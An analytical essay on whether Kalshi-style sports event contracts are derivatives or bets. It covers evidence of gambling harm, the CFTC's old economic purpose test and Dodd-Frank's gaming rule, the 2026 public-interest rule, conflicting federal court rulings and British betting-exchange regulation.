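The simplest reply to the evidence of harm is that people like betting. Baker and colleagues found that about 70% of bettors made at least two more deposits after their first. They may have enjoyed betting, but people chasing losses or becoming addicted would also deposit again. The improvement in young men's mental health, if it is real, is more direct evidence of enjoyment. None of these studies estimates the dollar value of this enjoyment, so they can't show whether the benefits to most bettors outweigh the harm to a few.

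Defenders also say that exchanges draw people away from costlier or illegal bookmakers. This can account for much of the trading only if bettors in states without legal online sportsbooks were already using illegal ones. InGame reports estimates that Kalshi's share of the money bet reached only about 2% in states with mature, competitive sportsbooks. In California and Texas, which have no legal online sportsbooks, its customers must have come from illegal or offshore sites, social betting or trips to other states, or else not have bet before. Those who used to bet with an illegal bookmaker may well be better off on a regulated exchange, but those who didn't bet before have taken on a new risk.

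Evidence from earlier legalisations is mixed. Reason Foundation's *New data shows no surge in problem gambling following sports betting expansion* cites Maryland, where the share of adults with a gambling disorder fell from 3.4% in 2010, before the state had casinos, to 1.9% in 2017, when it had six. A state report found that residents were spending about as much time and money on gambling as before, but now at legal venues in Maryland. This is good evidence that legal gambling can replace other gambling, but the effects of casinos, which people have to drive to, are a poor guide to the effects of betting apps.

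Research on sports betting itself suggests less switching. Baker and colleagues found that lottery spending rose slightly and online poker spending did not fall. But Arnesen and Matsuzawa cite a study in which legal sports betting reduced the amount wagered on video lottery machines in West Virginia by $900 million, so some gamblers do switch between products. They also cite a survey in which illegal sports bettors reported betting considerably more when betting was legal. Legal sportsbooks may have handled these bettors' money more safely, but the bettors may also have lost more because they bet more.

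If governments restrict legal betting too tightly, some bettors could also switch from legal to offshore or illegal sites. In the University of Maryland's *Sports Betting Boom*, an economist predicts that limiting tax deductions for losses will push many professional and high-volume bettors to make this switch. He thinks the tax change affects casual fans much less, so the warning applies less to measures such as a higher age limit.

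The claim that most people lose little has the best support. Baker and colleagues divided bettors into three equal groups by how much they deposited over the whole study:

| Group | Average total deposits | Share of all deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | $26 | 0.4% |
| Middle third | $162 | 2.3% |
| Highest third | $6,816 | 97.3% |

Most people in the lower two groups couldn't have lost enough to damage their finances. The typical Polymarket user in Pew's six-week sample also lost very little.

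In Connecticut, problem and at-risk gamblers make up 7% of residents but provide 71% of the state's revenue from all legal gambling, not just sports betting, according to research described in Fortune (2024). In a later version of their paper, Baker and colleagues say the harm from online sports betting falls mainly on frequent bettors and households with low savings.

This makes it easier to protect people without reducing most customers' enjoyment. An automatic limit of $200 a quarter, which customers could raise after a waiting period, would have affected few bettors in the lower two groups but made many of the heaviest bettors stop and decide whether to continue. It would also have threatened most of the sportsbooks' revenue, so companies are unlikely to adopt one unless regulators require it.

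## How regulators and courts have drawn the line

Only a regulator can force exchanges to adopt a deposit limit, and Americans still disagree about which regulator has authority over sports contracts. That depends on whether an event contract on a game is legally a derivative or a bet. Officials have tried to distinguish the two for half a century. Their oldest test came closest to measuring whether a market is useful, but Congress abolished it in 2000.

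### The economic purpose test

Before 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval to list a new futures contract. Under the economic purpose test, it had to show that businesses were likely to use the contract more than occasionally for hedging or pricing.

Pricing here means using the market's price to set the terms of another deal, as when a grain merchant offers farmers the Chicago wheat price minus 20 cents a bushel. Hardly anyone except bookmakers uses the odds on a single Lakers game to set a price, and few businesses regularly need to hedge the result, so a contract on that game would probably fail the test. A contract on a championship might pass, because insurers such as Game Point Capital cover team bonuses and could use it to hedge. Hedgers could account for a tiny share of the trading and the contract could still pass, as long as they used it regularly.

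The test didn't directly measure the value of a forecast. A hospital that hires nurses because of the price of an epidemic contract is neither hedging nor setting a price, so a market with many such users but no hedgers could have failed the test. But exchanges at least had to identify someone who needed the market for something other than speculation.

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 ended the test and let exchanges certify their own contracts. The CFTC now considers the test controversial, hard to administer and of limited use in deciding whether to ban a contract, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026). It was hard to predict who would use a contract that didn't exist yet, but the problem is smaller for contracts that already trade, because an exchange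 can ask its customers what they are hedging.

### The special rule on gaming

Congress partly changed its mind in 2010. The Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis, contains a "special rule" that lets the CFTC ban event contracts it finds contrary to the public interest. The rule applies to contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, activity that is illegal under federal or state law, gaming (which Congress didn't define), or something similar.

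Blanche Lincoln, who chaired the Senate's agriculture committee, explained the rule in an exchange with Senator Dianne Feinstein. Lincoln said it would be easy to build event contracts around the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby or the Masters golf tournament, but that these would have no real commercial purpose and people would use them solely for gambling. Feinstein asked whether the CFTC could treat a contract as gaming if people used it mainly for speculation rather than hedging, and Lincoln said that was the intent.

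Lincoln's standard is much tougher than the old one. If an insurer hedges bonuses every season in a market where fans supply 99% of the money, the contract is used for more than occasional hedging but is still mainly speculative. Known hedges are a tiny fraction of sports trading on Kalshi, so sports contracts would easily fail Lincoln's standard. Some respectable futures markets might have trouble meeting it too, since speculators do much of their trading. The standard comes from a speech and isn't in the text that Congress passed.

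Dodd-Frank also shows that Congress didn't always favour the more useful market. In 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on films' box-office receipts, which could have helped investors in a film limit their losses. Hollywood's main studios objected, and Congress banned the contracts in Dodd-Frank. Box-office receipts and onions are still the only two things federal law excludes by name from its definition of a commodity.

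In 2011 the CFTC implemented the special rule through its own Rule 40.11. The law firm Cahill notes that Rule 40.11 banned contracts in the listed categories without defining them or specifically requiring the public-interest analysis the law calls for. Nearly every attempt to apply the rule has led to a dispute. In 2012 the CFTC rejected election contracts from an exchange called Nadex, partly because it thought an election's economic effects were too unpredictable for hedging. This reasoning brought back much of the economic purpose test, which Congress had not restored.

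In 2020 another exchange, ErisX, proposed contracts on NFL games for businesses such as sportsbooks and stadium vendors to use as hedges. It withdrew them in 2021, before the CFTC had ruled. Four years later, Kalshi opened a sports market to the general public.

### Kalshi's arguments in 2024 and now

In 2023 the CFTC used the special rule to stop Kalshi from listing contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued, arguing that a contract involves gaming only if it depends on a game, which an election is not. It cited Lincoln's sporting examples as evidence that Congress hadn't wanted sports betting on derivatives exchanges, and told the courts that contracts on games were unlikely to serve a commercial or hedging purpose.

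Judge Jia Cobb ruled for Kalshi in September 2024, finding that its election contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. She wrote that the case wasn't about whether she liked the product or thought trading it was a good idea. The federal appeals court in Washington then refused to suspend her ruling while the CFTC appealed, and the agency later dropped the appeal.

Kalshi now argues that its sports contracts are swaps, a type of derivative, and that only federal regulators have authority over them. The legal definition of a swap includes a contract that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A basketball game can affect a bar's revenue or a team's ticket sales, so a contract on the game arguably qualifies as a swap.

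Some of this is consistent with what Kalshi said in 2024. The special rule says that the CFTC "may" ban gaming contracts, which implies that they can be legal on CFTC-regulated exchanges if the agency doesn't ban them. Kalshi can therefore accept that sports contracts involve gaming and still argue that federal law governs them. Its claims that the contracts serve a commercial purpose are much harder to reconcile with its 2024 statement. Opponents cite the company's own statements in a letter to the CFTC in the *2026 Membership Book*, arguing that the special rule prohibits sports contracts. For ordinary games, the 2024 statement is more plausible than the claims of commercial purpose, because little evidence of hedging has emerged.

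### Why the CFTC accepts most sports contracts

In 2024, under the previous administration, the CFTC proposed to ban all gaming contracts. The CFTC (2026) withdrew the proposal in February, and its new chairman, Michael Selig, called it a "frolic into merit regulation". Merit regulation means judging whether a product is worth having, not only whether companies sell it honestly. Selig's objection resembles Cochrane's argument, in reply to Posner and Weyl, that regulators can't reliably tell which financial products are worthwhile.

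The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), nevertheless requires some judgement of a contract's merit. One of its general factors is how much the contract contributes to "price discovery", the process by which trading reveals what something is worth or, for an event contract, how probable the event is. The others are threats to the market's integrity and the exchange's ability to police its contracts.

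The CFTC argues that continuous buying and selling produces a price that the public can read as an event's probability. It describes prediction markets as a source of reliable information for the news media, sports leagues, financial institutions and everyday Americans. It also says they can be used for hedging, since sporting events generate billions of dollars in economic activity and affect regional and national markets. A market on a score or a season's result therefore seems useful for both forecasting and hedging, because its probability can be estimated and money depends on it.

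The CFTC mostly cites research on economics for these general claims. It quotes Diercks and colleagues' study of Kalshi's economic forecasts and cites another paper on economic forecasting. The line about billions of dollars comes from a brief that the CFTC filed in a case about Nevada. Even if the line is true, it concerns the importance of the event rather than the value of knowing its probability.

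The CFTC also distinguishes exchanges from sportsbooks, where the company typically controls the odds. But the public can estimate the probability of a game's outcome from those odds too.

The agency is much warier of some other sports contracts. In remarks carried by Mondo Visione, a financial news service, it identifies player injuries, officiating, altercations and pre-college sport as carrying heightened risks. One person can often decide such an outcome or learn it early. A referee can settle a contract on the next foul by calling one, and someone could profit from a contract on a player's injury by hurting him. A final score is harder to fix because it depends on two whole teams, as is a season's result, which depends on dozens of games.

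This is a sensible way to protect sport, but it doesn't identify the useful forecasts, because a result that is hard to fix may still be one that nobody needs to predict. The CFTC comes closer to testing usefulness when it treats casino-style games of chance as likely to be contrary to the public interest. Anyone can calculate the odds on a fair roulette wheel, so trading on it produces no new information. The CFTC would treat poker differently, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming, Draws Line on Micro-Bets*, because skill matters over the many rounds of an organised tournament.

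### The final rule of December 2026

The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026. Sieroty (2026), in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, reports the rule's wording on sport from a letter by Kalshi lawyer William Havemann. Under that wording, contracts on the "aggregated outcomes" of professional or college sports events are unlikely to be contrary to the public interest, especially if they settle on objective, verifiable criteria and the exchange monitors trading, bars certain people from trading and works with the sport's governing bodies.

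According to Havemann, contracts will be contrary to the public interest if they involve injuries, officiating, fights, sport below college level or "discrete actions involving specific participants". A contract on whether a player makes his next free throw seems clearly to involve a discrete action. It is less clear how the phrase applies to his total points in a game, which he can also keep down on purpose.

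The final rule also narrows which contracts the CFTC will examine. According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), a contract now "involves" a listed activity only if something that happens in that activity determines the payout. Even then, the CFTC has to decide whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The regulator now has to find a reason to ban a contract, whereas before 2000 the exchange had to prove that the contract had a purpose.

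The table compares the old economic purpose test with the new rule for five contracts. The entries are estimates because nobody has formally applied the old test to these contracts.

| Contract on | Regular use by businesses | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| The winner of an ordinary game | Rare | Probably allowed |
| The winner of a championship | Some, to hedge bonuses | Probably allowed |
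| An injury to a star player | Possible, by his team or its insurer | Contrary to the public interest |
| A word in a politician's speech | Almost none | Probably not covered |
| The next interest-rate decision | Common | Not covered |

A team that must keep paying an injured star has a better reason to hedge than almost anyone betting on who wins a game. The CFTC still has good grounds to ban contracts on player injuries, because the danger to players is more important than the hedge. Mention markets, which are bets on what someone will say, can avoid the special rule because a speech is neither a game nor a war. But exchanges have a separate duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate, and the contracts on Coinbase's investor call would be hard to defend under it.

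Examining every market individually would be an enormous job for the CFTC. Kalshi alone had listed tens of thousands of sports markets by the end of 2025. CME Group (2026), which runs several of the largest US futures exchanges, described the June proposal in a comment letter as a set of factors to apply "on a contract-by-contract basis". But one filing can cover many markets, as Kalshi's first sports filing did by leaving the team and the title open. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* puts new event-contract listings in 2025 at about 1,600, which is more manageable.

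A day before it approved the rule, the CFTC proposed another on how exchanges treat ordinary customers. Gayed reports that the proposal would restrict advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style displays of odds and funding accounts with credit cards, and gambling regulators write similar rules. The CFTC had counted about 1.55 million customer accounts trading sports contracts in December 2025, so it has good reason to consider casual bettors even though it calls the product a derivative.

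### Swaps and sportsbook bets

Under Kalshi's reading of the word "swap", a contract on a Lakers game is a swap because the game has economic consequences. By the same reasoning, a $40 bet on the Lakers at a sportsbook looks like a swap too. Federal law generally forbids companies to offer swaps to ordinary people except on a registered exchange, so state-licensed sportsbooks would be breaking the law by taking such bets.

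In October 2026, the CFTC released two rules on what counts as a swap. One excludes bets with licensed sportsbooks and casinos from the definition, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks Takes Effect*. The other, still a proposal, would explicitly include event contracts. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the aim as affirming the agency's "exclusive jurisdiction" over contracts on sport, politics and culture, so that states could not regulate them.

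Under this arrangement, two people can bet on the same game at the same price and payout, yet one legally holds a swap and the other a bet because they used different kinds of company. This distinction may be a workable way to divide responsibility between regulators, but it isn't evidence that the swap produces a more useful forecast than the bet.

Courts may reject the CFTC's definition. In 2024, federal judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Congress gave regulators some power to define "swap" further, which helps the CFTC, but judges will decide how far that power extends.

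### Conflicting rulings from the appeals courts

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether states can enforce their gambling laws against Kalshi. The Third Circuit ruled for the company in 2026 in *KalshiEX v. Flaherty*, stopping New Jersey from treating Kalshi's sports contracts as unlicensed bets. In a passage that the CFTC's June proposal quotes, the court said Congress had amended the law "to do away with the patchwork of state regulations" and given the CFTC sole authority over futures trading on licensed exchanges. On this reasoning, whether a contract trades on a licensed exchange matters more than its resemblance to a bet.

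The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and California, has ruled against Kalshi twice. In the Nevada case, it held that the company's sports contracts are wagers rather than swaps, and left Nevada free to enforce its gambling rules. It sent the question of election contracts back to a lower court, so sports and election contracts could end up under different rules there. In September it held that two Native American tribes were likely to win their claim that Kalshi's sports contracts break the federal law on tribal gambling. It found that federal derivatives law doesn't displace the tribal gambling law.

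According to Havemann, the Nevada ruling relied heavily on the old Rule 40.11, which the judges read as banning all gaming contracts. If the CFTC's own rule prohibited the contracts, Kalshi could hardly claim that federal law protected them from the states. The judges said their reading would hold until the agency amended the rule as it had proposed. Havemann therefore argues that the new rule makes the point moot, and he has asked the court to delay putting its ruling into effect while Kalshi prepares an appeal to the Supreme Court.

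His argument about the old rule is good, though the new rule takes effect only 60 days after its official publication. The argument is weaker on the definition of a swap, because changing Rule 40.11 doesn't turn a wager into a swap. Kalshi could still lose in the Ninth Circuit if the part of the ruling about swaps can stand by itself.

The courts were interpreting laws about who regulates what, and neither circuit's ruling depends on whether anybody uses the market's prices. The swap definition comes closest to addressing that question because it refers to economic consequences. But those are the consequences of the event, so even a strict court could accept that a game affects bars and broadcasters without deciding whether they need its odds.

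### New Jersey's petition and other objections

New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on 2 September 2026 to overturn the Third Circuit's decision. The state argues that Kalshi must follow New Jersey's gambling laws (Brodner, 2026, *New Jersey petitions Supreme Court to block Kalshi*). Kalshi has told the justices that it opposes review for now (Horney, 2026, *Kalshi Opposes SCOTUS Review of Prediction Markets, for Now*). It won in the Third Circuit and has little to gain from a quick review.

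New Jersey brought the challenge that ended the federal ban on state-approved sports betting in 2018, over the opposition of the national leagues (Babar, 2026, *Place Your Bets*). The NFL now sides with the state. In a brief supporting the petition, it warns of a regulatory gap that could put consumers and the integrity of sport at risk, ReadWrite reports. The CFTC counts sports leagues among those who benefit from these markets' information, but the NFL, the country's richest league, evidently considers the risks more important.

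Ohio, 38 other states, the District of Columbia and the Cabazon Band, a Californian tribe, have also urged the Supreme Court to take the case (Tupikova (2026), *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). In a brief, two associations of gambling regulators complain that federal law shields a Kalshi contract from state law in New Jersey while the same contract is subject to state law elsewhere (described in Tupikova (2026), *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi*). This inconsistency is a strong reason for the Court to hear the case, whichever side is right.

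The objectors have money at stake as well as principles. States tax licensed sportsbooks, and many tribes depend on casino income. But Utah, which bans gambling, has no such taxes to protect, and its Republican governor, Spencer Cox, is still among the most vocal critics, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations*. For Utah, federal control means residents can legally bet on sport even though the state forbids it.

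### Betting exchanges in Britain

British law treats betting exchanges as gambling, which avoids most of this argument. The Gambling Act 2005 defines betting broadly enough to cover a wager on the outcome of almost any event, including an election. A company that matches bettors, as Betfair does, needs a "betting intermediary" licence from the Gambling Commission, but it doesn't have to show that its prices provide useful information. The commission's legal objectives are to keep crime out of gambling, to keep gambling fair and open, and to protect children and vulnerable people.

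A gambling licence doesn't prevent an exchange from producing forecasts. The prices are still public, and British newspapers regularly quote betting odds during elections. The licence also brings some of the protections that American exchanges lack. Every online gambling company with a British licence has to join GAMSTOP, which lets people exclude themselves from all of these companies at once.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator, oversees spread betting, even on sport. In a spread bet, the customer wins or loses more with every point by which the result differs from a quoted figure. A spread bet on the total score of a rugby match is therefore a regulated investment, while an ordinary bet on the same total is gambling, even though both involve the same forecast.

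The choice of regulator can still indirectly affect how useful a market is. A pension fund or an insurer may be unwilling, or not allowed, to hedge on a gambling site, and without them a market on inflation could stay too small to produce a good price. Economic contracts haven't become a large part of Betfair's trading, which fits this concern, but they haven't become a large part of Kalshi's either, despite its federal derivatives licence.
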